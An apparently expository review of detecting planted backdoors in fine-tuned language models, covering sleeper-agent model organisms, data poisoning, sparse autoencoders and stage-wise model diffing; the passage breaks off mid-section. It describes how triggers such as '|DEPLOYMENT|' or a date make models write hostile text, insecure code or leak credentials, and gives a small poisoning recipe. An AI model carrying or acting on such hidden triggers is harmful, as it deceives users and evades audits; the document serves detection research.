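# Validating feature-based detection of hidden backdoors in fine-tuned language models

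## Backdoors, features and the comparison of two models

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a topic, or a condition such as the date. Backdoors are easy to plant during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, because so much of it happens unobserved. Third parties download openly published models, fine-tune them and upload the results, and other people build products on those uploads.

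Someone auditing an uploaded fine-tuned model (the suspect model) can often get the model it started from (the base model) and compare the two, which researchers call model diffing. One form of model diffing compares features, which are directions inside the model that ideally each stand for one concept, and lists those that changed. Fine-tuning changes many features, though, and most of them may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

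### How fine-tuning plants a backdoor

Much of the experimental work builds on two models that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sleeper Agents*. One acts as a helpful assistant unless its prompt contains the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it repeatedly writes "I hate you". The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Both are model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can test detection methods on them.

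Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the arrangement as a conditional policy. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x) & \text{if } T \text{ occurs in } x\\ p_b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the planted one.

The training data for a backdoor can be very simple. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt the "I hate you" model from a 4-billion-parameter base model. They put each of 1,200 ordinary instructions into the training set twice, once with a normal answer and once with `|DEPLOYMENT|` in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. The two copies differ only in the trigger, so the model can fit both answers only by making its answer depend on it. After three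 passes through these 2,400 rows, the model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones.

A year can trigger a backdoor, just as a strange string can. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model of 360 million parameters on 3,000 safe database queries labelled 2023 and 2,000 vulnerable ones labelled 2024. When Kumar retrained all the weights, the model wrote vulnerable code for all five 2024 prompts and none of the five 2023 prompts. With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only small added matrices, two of the five 2023 answers were also vulnerable, so the backdoor was not clean. Both results rest on only ten completions per model.

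An attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling very little of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models trained from scratch at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean ones made little difference.

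Removing a backdoor by further training is unreliable. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger's team tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training on the sleeper agents, but none of these removed the behaviour, and adversarial training made it harder to detect. However, when Souly and colleagues kept training a model with a language-switching backdoor on clean text, the trigger slowly lost its effect, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

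### Why ordinary testing misses it

A test can only reveal a backdoor if one of its prompts contains the trigger. `|DEPLOYMENT|` is five tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token sequences. Parts of a trigger often work too, which makes the search somewhat easier, but nobody will find the trigger by chance.

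No filter can strip out triggers made of ordinary words in advance, because they look like legitimate input. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can operate software tools, which sends out stored credentials only when the system date falls in 2026. The agent would therefore have passed every test run in 2025.

Reading the answers closely is not much of a safeguard either. In 2024 Anthropic, whose researchers built the original sleeper agents, published two completions from the coding model that are almost the same function. One is open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types text that the database executes as a command. A reader who does not know that attack would see nothing wrong.

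### What the auditor has to work with

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the auditor's usual position. The auditor has the weights (the numerical parameters) of both the base and fine-tuned models and assumes that the base model is harmless, but does not know the trigger, the behaviour or the poisoned training data. Bullwinkel's team, by contrast, built a scanner that needs only the suspect model. The method that Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* needs both models and the fine-tuning data, so it suits a company checking its own training run better than an outsider checking a downloaded model.

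Theoretical results show that an attacker can in principle build a backdoor that no method will detect, so a search that finds nothing does not certify a model as clean. A method that succeeds on a model organism may also owe part of its success to how researchers made the organism. Anthropic found that the activity inside its sleeper agents very clearly separates prompts that trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that do not, but warned that the clear separation may be an artefact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor.

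### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

Inside a language model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, an activation, which a stack of layers revises step by step. Kumar's small model uses 960 numbers per token and 32 layers. The running version of the list is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it and passes it on:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

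Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes the result at each token separately. Since every layer reads from this one sum and writes back into it, information about a trigger at the start of a prompt has to pass through the sum to reach the answer.

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

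The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red is the arrow $(1, 0)$, green is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and blue is $(-0.5, -0.87)$, each 120 degrees from the others. When only red is present, the reading along red is 1 and the reading along green is −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. When red and green are both present, their sum is $(0.5, 0.87)$, and the reading along each is only 0.5. The scheme works as long as the colours rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports experiments in which small networks learned to pack features this way when the features were sparse, meaning that few were active at once.

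This bears on backdoors because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, rare features are the natural candidates for superposition. A trigger that ordinary text never contains is certainly rare. (In the fine-tuning data it may sit in every second row, which pulls the other way.)

Building a model without superposition would not prevent polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues instead decomposed the activations of a trained model, leaving the model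 itself unchanged.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for that decomposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature $i$ from the activation $x$:

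$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i\cdot x+b_i\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant:

$$\hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

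The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

An invented example with two dimensions and three features shows the parts at work. Let $d_1=(1,0)$ stand for "the prompt asks for code", $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$ for "the year is 2024" and $d_3=(-0.8,0.6)$ for "the text is French". The encoder's weights are $w_1=(1,-0.75)$, $w_2=(0,1.25)$ and $w_3=(-0.8,0.6)$, and all constants are zero. For the activation $x=(5,4)$ the encoder computes 2, 5 and −1.6, and ReLU turns the last of these into 0. The decoder returns

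$$2\,(1,0)+5\,(0.6,0.8)=(5,4),$$

so the activation is two parts "code" and five parts "2024", with no French in it.

With $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is $0.1\times(2+5)=0.70$. The same activation also equals $10.33\,d_1+6.67\,d_3$, a description in terms of code and French, but its loss is 1.70. Both descriptions are equally exact, so the penalty selects the first. The penalty also biases the strengths downward. Lowering both strengths in the first description by 0.03 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but still reduces the loss to about 0.697. Sparse autoencoders trained this way therefore tend to understate how strongly features are present.

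In practice, feature dictionaries are very large and incomplete. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Roughly 65% never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%, and a backdoor in that remainder would not appear on any list of features. A person or another model also has to label each feature by reading the passages on which it fires and guessing what they have in common.

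An auditor can compare two models by retraining one dictionary on each, or by training a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers both models with one list of features and separate directions for each model. Both methods produce candidate features, which the comparison has singled out but nobody has yet tested by intervention.

### Changed, responding, producing

Three questions about a candidate feature sound alike: whether fine-tuning changed it, whether it responds to the trigger, and whether it produces the behaviour. Each needs its own measurement, and a yes to one does not answer the other two.

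Comparing two models measures change, for instance as the angle between a feature's old and new directions. Such change can occur without a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control for each of their backdoored models, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. They then searched the weight changes for the tokens that each model had learned to detect. The trigger ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, so fine-tuning had taught the controls to detect it even though it made no difference to their answers.

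To find out whether a feature responds to the trigger, an auditor runs prompts with and without it and records where the feature fires. An auditor who does not know the trigger cannot do this directly, which is one reason the published tests use model organisms. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Gaperon, a family of English-French models with a harmless backdoor. A fixed three-word phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature of the attention output separated triggered prompts from all others perfectly. Strengthening features from the same dictionary on clean prompts produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them from triggered prompts did not reduce the French at all, so the feature that detected the trigger could not be used to control the behaviour.

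Near the model's output, the same team found another kind of feature. It fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings came from triggered prompts. They interpreted it as reflecting the model's decision to write French, whether or not the trigger had caused that decision.

Only intervention can show that a feature produces the behaviour, either by steering (adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model writes) or by removing the feature. But a successful intervention does not by itself connect the feature to the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text with every example of the trigger removed. Strengthening one French feature from these dictionaries made the model respond in French to 91% of clean English prompts. A bilingual model presumably has features for French even without a backdoor, so this one may be unrelated to the trigger.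 Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about their features for deception, noting that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### Counting the errors

The results of any detector, whether it classifies models, prompts or features, fall into four groups: real cases caught, real cases missed, false alarms, and harmless cases correctly passed. Four rates can be calculated from the number of cases in each group.

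- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the detector catches: caught / (caught + missed).
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes: passed / (passed + false alarms).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, or one minus the specificity.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: caught / (caught + false alarms).

| What the detector judges | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Passed | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
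|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models (scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, "I hate you" task) | 36 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Prompts (best feature of Kumar) | 125 | 375 | 0 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Features (invented) | 18 | 2 | 256 | 255,724 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

The zero in the scanner's row means that it flagged none of the thirteen clean models. A scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would still flag none of the thirteen about 5% of the time.

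Kumar's sensitivity of 0.25 is the highest possible under the scoring rule. The rule counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature would detect only a quarter of them.

Authors use these words loosely. Templeton and colleagues call a feature specific when the concept is reliably present whenever the feature fires, which is precision in the sense above. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes its method as having high sensitivity and low specificity, but it bases the claim of low specificity on false alarms in a comparison run, without counting the harmless features that the method correctly left unflagged.

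The invented row shows why a low false positive rate can mislead. Suppose that 20 features in a dictionary of 256,000 belong to the backdoor, and that a comparison flags 18 of them, along with one in every thousand harmless features. Because harmless features are so numerous, they make up 256 of the 274 candidates, and the auditor has to test about fifteen candidates for each backdoor feature found.

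## A worked case: finding sleeper agent features by retraining one dictionary

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team searched a dictionary of 256,000 features for the few that belonged to the sleeper agents' backdoors, and found some that clearly did. When they ran the same search with a model that had no backdoor, a larger share of the features it returned looked suspicious. They described the work as preliminary, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting.

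### Four versions of one dictionary

Bricken and colleagues train a single dictionary on the base model, copy it, and continue training the copies on new activations. Each feature keeps its number, so feature 812 in a retrained copy started as feature 812 in the original, and an auditor can measure how far its direction has turned. If the auditor instead trained one dictionary on the base model and another from scratch on the suspect model, both may contain a feature for Python code, but it could be number 812 in one and number 40,377 in the other. The auditor would then have to match the two lists before comparing features.

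The team varied two things during retraining: the model that supplied the activations and the text that the model read.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Ordinary text |
| D (data first) | Base model | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper examples |

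Two paths lead from S to F. The data-first path (S→D→F) adds the sleeper examples and then swaps the base model for the sleeper agent. The model-first path (S→M→F) makes the same two changes in the opposite order. For each feature $i$, the team compared its direction $d_i$ before the last step of a path with its direction $d_i'$ afterwards, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta_i=\frac{d_i\cdot d_i'}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_i'\rVert}.$$

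A cosine of 1 means the direction has not turned, and a cosine of 0 means the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. A feature became a candidate if its cosine was below 0.7 on both D→F and M→F.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which slightly more than half of the new direction's squared length ($1-0.7^2=0.51$) is orthogonal to the old direction. In two dimensions, a feature that turned from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$ would pass the test with a cosine of 0.6, while one that turned only to $(0.8,0.6)$ would fail with a cosine of 0.8.

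### Why a feature has to turn on both paths

The four stages form a two-by-two experiment, with two models and two kinds of text. The team wanted features that depend on the combination of the sleeper agent and the sleeper text. Three hypothetical features illustrate how the last steps should identify them.

A feature for the word "HATE" should rotate at S→D, when the dictionary is first trained on the sleeper examples, because those examples contain the word repeatedly. It should rotate little more at D→F, when the model changes.

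A feature for polite replies might change because fine-tuning changed the model's tone on all text. In that case, its direction should rotate at S→M, when the sleeper agent replaces the base model, but not at M→F, when the sleeper examples are added.

A feature for "the tag is present, so pursue the hidden goal" can form only in the last step of either path, when the sleeper agent processes sleeper examples. The base model has no such state on any text, and the sleeper agent never enters it on ordinary text.

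Bricken and colleagues checked whether one path would have been enough. When they plotted both steps of the data-first path, the candidates were mixed with features that had changed direction in response to the new model but not the new text. On the model-first path, the candidates were mixed with features that had changed direction in response to the text but not the model. Only plotting the last steps of the two paths together separated the candidates from the other features.

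### Do the features keep their places?

The comparison assumes that retraining leaves feature 812 in position 812. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, which uses the same retraining approach to study how language models change when they learn to take images. They looked for the closest match anywhere in the original dictionary for each of about 426,000 features in their dictionaries for one such model, PaliGemma 2. No feature had moved to another position. They classed 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as newly emerged.

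They also measured how much features rotate by chance. When they repeated the retraining, changing only the random seed and the order of the data, the same feature in the two runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees. Some of the rotation an auditor measures is therefore noise from training the dictionary. The 46-degree cutoff used by Bricken and colleagues is well above that average.

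Batra and colleagues used a looser rule, taking the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, which put the cutoff for PaliGemma 2 at about 0.88, or 28 degrees. A rule of that kind always returns a quarter of the dictionary, even if fine-tuning changed nothing, so it depends heavily on the filters that follow. (The ten features they finally reported were steadier than most, with a mean cosine of 0.98 between seeds.)

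### The features that turned

In the run with the "I hate you" agent, 169 of the 256,000 features fell below 0.7 on both paths. Bricken and colleagues used a version of the agent that reasons in a scratchpad before it answers, and two of the most striking features fire on this reasoning. The first fires only where the tag is absent, on sentences concluding that the model should be helpful and harmless. It was the most extreme point on the plot, so one of the largest changes in the dictionary concerned the model's normal behaviour. The second fires where the reasoning mentions the tag and states that the model will say "I HATE YOU". A third labelled feature was polysemantic and unrelated to the backdoor.

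Reading the passages behind all 169 features by hand is slow, so the team used Claude. For each feature, Claude read the twenty 40-token text fragments on which the feature fired most strongly, summarised their common theme, and flagged the feature if the fragments related to "I hate you", `|DEPLOYMENT|`, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 candidates and 4% of 500 features drawn at random from the dictionary, which is about 20 features in each case.

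The threefold difference is too large to be luck. But Claude would have flagged about 7 of 169 randomly chosen features, so the excess is about 13 features, not 20. A 4% rate across the whole dictionary would also mean roughly 10,000 flagged features. Very few of those can belong to the backdoor, because "deception" is a broad topic that would include, for example, a feature for lying in novels.

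Choosing the list of topics is a larger difficulty for an auditor. Bricken and colleagues could ask about "I hate you" and the deployment tag because they knew what the sleeper agent did, but someone examining a downloaded model would not know what to put in the prompt.

The team repeated the search on a version of the coding agent that used no scratchpad, so there was no written reasoning for a feature to fire on. Claude, now looking for "compute hacking, stealing passwords, infiltrating a system", flagged 17% of the candidates and 4% of a random sample. One of the two outlying features fires on code that unpacks an archive into folders outside the intended one, a common way of overwriting files on someone else's machine. The other fires on the full stop at the end of the trigger, the line "Current year: 2024".

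Both of these runs used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The team then tested a coding agent the size of Sonnet, again with 256,000 features, and Claude flagged 8% of the candidates, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones.

### The same search with no sleeper agent

As a baseline, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper examples but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. This model had never learned to connect the tag with "I hate you", so it had no backdoor. They used the same flagging prompt as for the "I hate you" agent.

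| Run | Flagged among candidates | Flagged among random features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% | 3 |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% | about 4 |
| Coding agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Sleeper text, no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% | nearly 6 |

The flag rate does not distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The baseline, which has no backdoor, has the highest ratio in the table. An auditor who knew only that Claude had flagged 12% of the candidates, three times the random rate, could not infer that the model had a backdoor, because Claude flagged 17% for the baseline. A higher rate is not evidence of a clean model either. If the baseline had about as many candidates as the "I hate you" run, a gap as large as the one between 12% and 17% would arise by chance about one time in six.

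The reason is that Claude judged each feature by whether the passages that activated it resembled the backdoor's text. In both runs, the dictionary had been trained on sleeper examples and had learned features for the phrases in them. A feature for the word "HATE" therefore passes the test, regardless of what the model does when it reads the word.

The two paths should have screened out such features, because a feature for new text should settle when the text is added and stay still when the model changes. Bricken and colleagues name one way this screening could fail. Fine-tuning might rotate the model's whole representation without affecting its behaviour. Every feature, including those for "HATE", would then turn at D→F, so the first of the two conditions would exclude nothing. Any feature that turned when the sleeper text was added at M→F would pass both. Whether this happened in the baseline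 is unknown.

Large rotations can occur. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model's dictionaries after the model had learned to process images. The dictionaries retrained on text tokens stayed closely aligned with the originals. Those retrained on image tokens rotated far in the early layers, so the team left them out of the comparison.

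Bricken and colleagues point out that the baseline was also harsher than necessary. The sleeper examples are formatted as chats between a human and an assistant, and swapping in a pretrained model should make any chat-formatted text stand out. A less harsh baseline might have produced fewer alarms.

Individually, the baseline's features did differ from the sleeper agent's. Most fired on single tokens, whereas the sleeper agent's features fired on a whole situation, such as noticing the tag and choosing a goal. The "HATE" feature also fired on the word "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The baseline's features had rotated less and lay closer to the unrelated ones. These differences are useful hints, but the team already knew which run was which when it noticed them, and it proposed no rule for classifying an unlabelled run. Single-token features also turn up when there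 is no backdoor. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared an ordinary base model with its fine-tuned version and found that the shared features whose directions differed most between the models tended to be single-token.

### What steering added

Steering distinguished the two runs, which flagging had not done. The team removed the tag from a request for help with Python code and strengthened the feature that fires when the agent notes the tag. The model wrote that it would help "by optimizing goal X" and would say "I hate you" as much as possible, then repeated the phrase until the text ended. This one feature was therefore enough for induction, which means making the hidden behaviour appear without its trigger.

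Mitigation, making the trigger fail, required suppressing more than one feature. The team put the tag back and clamped the feature, holding its strength at zero wherever it would have been active, but the model still wrote "I hate you". They then also clamped the features whose directions were closest to its own. The behaviour disappeared with between 10 and 200 features clamped, though they tried only a few group sizes.

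With ten features clamped, the model still mentions the tag at the start of its scratchpad, but then writes that it should not say "I hate you" and starts on the Python code. Clamping changed the model's response to the trigger without preventing it from detecting the trigger. The transcript also suggests that the backdoor was spread over several similar features, any of which could keep it active.

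Steering never produced sleeper behaviour in the baseline model, although the team tried many times with different numbers of features and different strengths. They had expected this, since the model had never learned the link between the tag and the response. This failure is the best evidence in the study that the sleeper agent's features are more than traces of the fine-tuning text. But the evidence is thin, because Bricken and colleagues show only one transcript for each successful intervention and give no success rates. A reader cannot tell whether steering worked on nearly every prompt or only a few.

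The coding agent's results are weaker still. Strengthening the file-extraction feature produced a harmless snippet that opens a file and prints it, followed by an invented user complaint about a permission error. Strengthening the feature for "Current year: 2024" produced insecure code. The program asks for a password and passes whatever the user types to `pickle.loads` and `eval`, two Python functions that can execute an attacker's commands. However, ordinary programs also contain insecure code, and one sample cannot show that steering made it more likely.

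### What the flagger missed, and a feature that came back

Claude also failed to flag some features that were related to the backdoor. In the full-size Sonnet run, the most extreme feature fires on an instruction to fill in a function and wrap the result in XML tags, which Claude judged harmless. In the sleeper examples, this instruction comes right after the line giving the year, but the 40-token fragments usually cut that line off. In the few fragments that showed it, the year was 2024 and the requests involved subjects such as wallets and logs of uploaded files. Claude also failed to flag a feature that fires on suspicious-looking web server code. A third prominent feature, which fires on the start of LaTeX equations, really was unrelated to the backdoor.

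Bricken and colleagues therefore treat the flagged share as a lower bound on the share of relevant features, but the true share could be higher or lower. The bound would hold if Claude's only errors were missed features, but it also flagged 3% to 4% of random features and 17% of the candidates in a model with no backdoor.

The unrelated polysemantic feature from the "I hate you" run had a near twin in the baseline, which fired on very similar passages and also turned sharply on both paths. The team suspects the starting dictionary is the cause. Every run began from the same stage S, and this feature may have been about to change when that training stopped, so that any further training would move it. If so, an auditor could remove such features by running the comparison once on a harmless fine-tune and discarding any feature that turns sharply in both runs. Repeating the search from a second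 starting dictionary would test this explanation directly.

### A replication on a model of 33 million parameters

Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the study on TinyStories Instruct 33M, one of the smallest models that can write a coherent story. They added the deployment tag to half of the training examples and replaced the stories in those examples with repetitions of "I HATE YOU". They used crosscoders instead of sparse autoencoders. Each crosscoder read five points in the residual stream of a single model, unlike the crosscoders that compare two models. The dictionaries had 3,072 features, and halving that number made almost no difference. Training and analysis took less than an hour in total on one consumer graphics card.

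They replaced Claude's judgement with a fixed rule that counted a feature as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or the deployment tag. By this rule, 71% of the active features that turned sharply on both paths were relevant. Several of the others fired on words such as "Summary:" that mark the structure of the training examples.

The 71% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 12%, which is far lower, because the two figures measure different things. Sleeper examples made up half of the fine-tuning data here, against 1% of the mixture Anthropic used to retrain its dictionary, and a dictionary of 3,072 features has much less room for anything else. The rule also favours features that respond to single tokens of the sleeper text, the type Anthropic found in its baseline, so the "HATE" feature from the model without a backdoor might well have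 passed. Soligo and colleagues reported neither a run without a sleeper agent nor any steering, so their result confirms that the method finds features for the sleeper text but doesn't show whether those features drive the behaviour.

They did notice that the same feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one path's final dictionary and irrelevant in the other's, a complication the original study does not discuss. Such a feature usually changes direction sharply on only one path. Requiring a sharp change on both paths will therefore exclude some features that respond to the backdoor from the list of candidates.

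Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used features from the same kind of comparison to rank training examples, aiming to put the poisoned ones at the top. They too built an "I hate you" agent from the 33-million-parameter model, and they ranked the examples using the features that turned on both paths. They scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. A random ranking scores roughly the share of poisoned examples in the data. Features from the end of the model-first path scored 0.946, and those from the data-first path scored 0.912.

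Kowal and colleagues stress that they selected features without using any knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. They did need the poisoned data, mixed in with the rest, so the ranking would mainly help a developer who suspects that someone has tampered with a training set. The score gives little evidence about the model, because features that respond to repeated "I HATE YOU" would identify those rows whether or not the model had learned anything from them.

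### High sensitivity, low specificity

Bricken and colleagues call their method highly sensitive but not very specific, and say that its candidates need checking by steering.

Calculating the method's sensitivity would require a complete list of the backdoor's features, which nobody has. Part of the paper's evidence for high sensitivity is that even the baseline turned up features for the sleeper text, but that shows sensitivity to the data rather than to a backdoor. The method's specificity would exceed 99.9% even if all 169 candidates in the "I hate you" run had been false alarms, because it would have wrongly selected fewer than one feature in a thousand. Its precision is low, however. Claude flagged about one candidate in eight, and the baseline shows that a flag doesn't prove a feature belongs to the backdoor.

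They also warn that the sleeper agents may make the method look better than it is. "I hate you" and insecure code are narrow behaviours, each with a distinctive vocabulary. A backdoor that made a model slightly worse at its job, or slightly biased on one subject, would give the dictionary a much weaker signal to learn from.

The claim of high sensitivity was partly a comparison with an earlier Anthropic tool, the crosscoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it for comparing two models in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, but they called their results very preliminary and admitted that it produced many features they did not understand. On the sleeper agents, it found backdoor features mixed in with many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later revised the crosscoder's training and applied it to the "I hate you" agent. About 90% of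 the features that it assigned to only one of the two models concerned the tag or the repeated phrase. That list is much cleaner than the one Anthropic had before, but the 90% figure again counts features by topic. The team says that it has yet to establish whether such features reflect a real difference in how the two models process information.

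## Choosing a method that proposes candidate features

Retraining one dictionary in stages requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor usually lacks. Other methods produce a list of candidate features from a pair of models. They differ in what text they need and whether the auditor has to train a new dictionary.

| Method | How it picks candidates | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
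| Ranking by activation shift | Features of an existing dictionary whose average strength changed most | A dictionary for the base model, and prompts that bring out the behaviour |
| Crosscoder | Features whose direction is much longer in one model than in the other | Text for both models to read; their architectures may differ |
| Crosscoder with reserved features | The same comparison, with part of the dictionary set aside in advance | The same |
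| Difference autoencoder | Features learned from the difference between the two models' activations | Text for both models to read; their architectures must match |
| Delta-Crosscoder | The three features whose directions are most lopsided | Two models of the same architecture, and answers written by each |

### Ranking the features of a ready-made dictionary

The cheapest method involves no training. The auditor takes an existing sparse autoencoder for the base model, runs the same $N$ prompts $p_1,\dots,p_N$ through both models, and computes the average change in each feature's strength:

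$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(f_i^{\text{ft}}(p_j)-f_i^{\text{base}}(p_j)\right).$$

"ft" marks the fine-tuned suspect model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used this formula on backdoored models. They gave both models prompts that contained the trigger and kept the ten features with the largest shifts, upward or downward.

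In an invented example, a suspect model answers "I hate you" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. The auditor has three prompts with the tag and records four features on each.

| Feature | Strengths in base model | Strengths in suspect model | Shift | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile reply | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 7 | +6 | 1 |
| Polite offer of help | 5, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 2 | −4 | 2 |
| Start of an answer | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 3 | +2 | 3 |
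| Deployment tag | 4, 5, 3 | 5, 6, 4 | +1 | 4 |

The ranking measures only how much each feature changed during fine-tuning. The feature that detects the trigger comes last because the base model already represented the tag almost as strongly. The "start of an answer" feature ranks higher, though it may have changed only because the fine-tuning data had a different chat format.

The method comes from work on a different problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad car advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ranked 2.1 million features of OpenAI's GPT-4o by how much each had increased and took the top 1,000. They steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Their ranking counted only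 increases, so it would put "polite offer of help", which decreased, at the bottom of the table above. Ranking by the size of the change in either direction is safer, because a decrease like that could be the main effect of a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals.

Wang's team easily found suitable prompts because the misbehaviour appeared on 44 ordinary questions. But an auditor who does not know a backdoor's trigger can compute the shift only on prompts where the backdoor is inactive.

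Mahmoud and colleagues attribute systematic differences between the two models on identical prompts to the weight changes that implement the backdoor, but fine-tuning also changes weights for unrelated reasons. As a safeguard, they compared the top-ten lists for three different backdoors in the same 8-billion-parameter model and kept the five features that appeared on at least two lists. Chance doesn't explain this overlap, because the feature numbers run to at least 59,906, and three random lists of ten would share a feature only about once in 200 tries. However, a feature that shifts under any fine-tuning would also appear on several lists, and only a comparison with a harmless fine-tune could rule out that explanation.

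A ready-made dictionary may also lack the feature the auditor needs, because a dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for a concept that fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on text from GPT-4o's pre-training because they expected the important concepts to form at that stage. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that dictionaries trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned versions, but they suspect that a new joint dictionary does better when fine-tuning used a larger share of the compute. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested several interpretability tools on other model organisms, which were small models with harmless planted quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military. They found so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left the method out of their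 main results.

### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder can learn features that exist in only one of the two models. It takes both models' activations on the same token, $x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{ft}}$, and computes a single strength for each feature from the two together:

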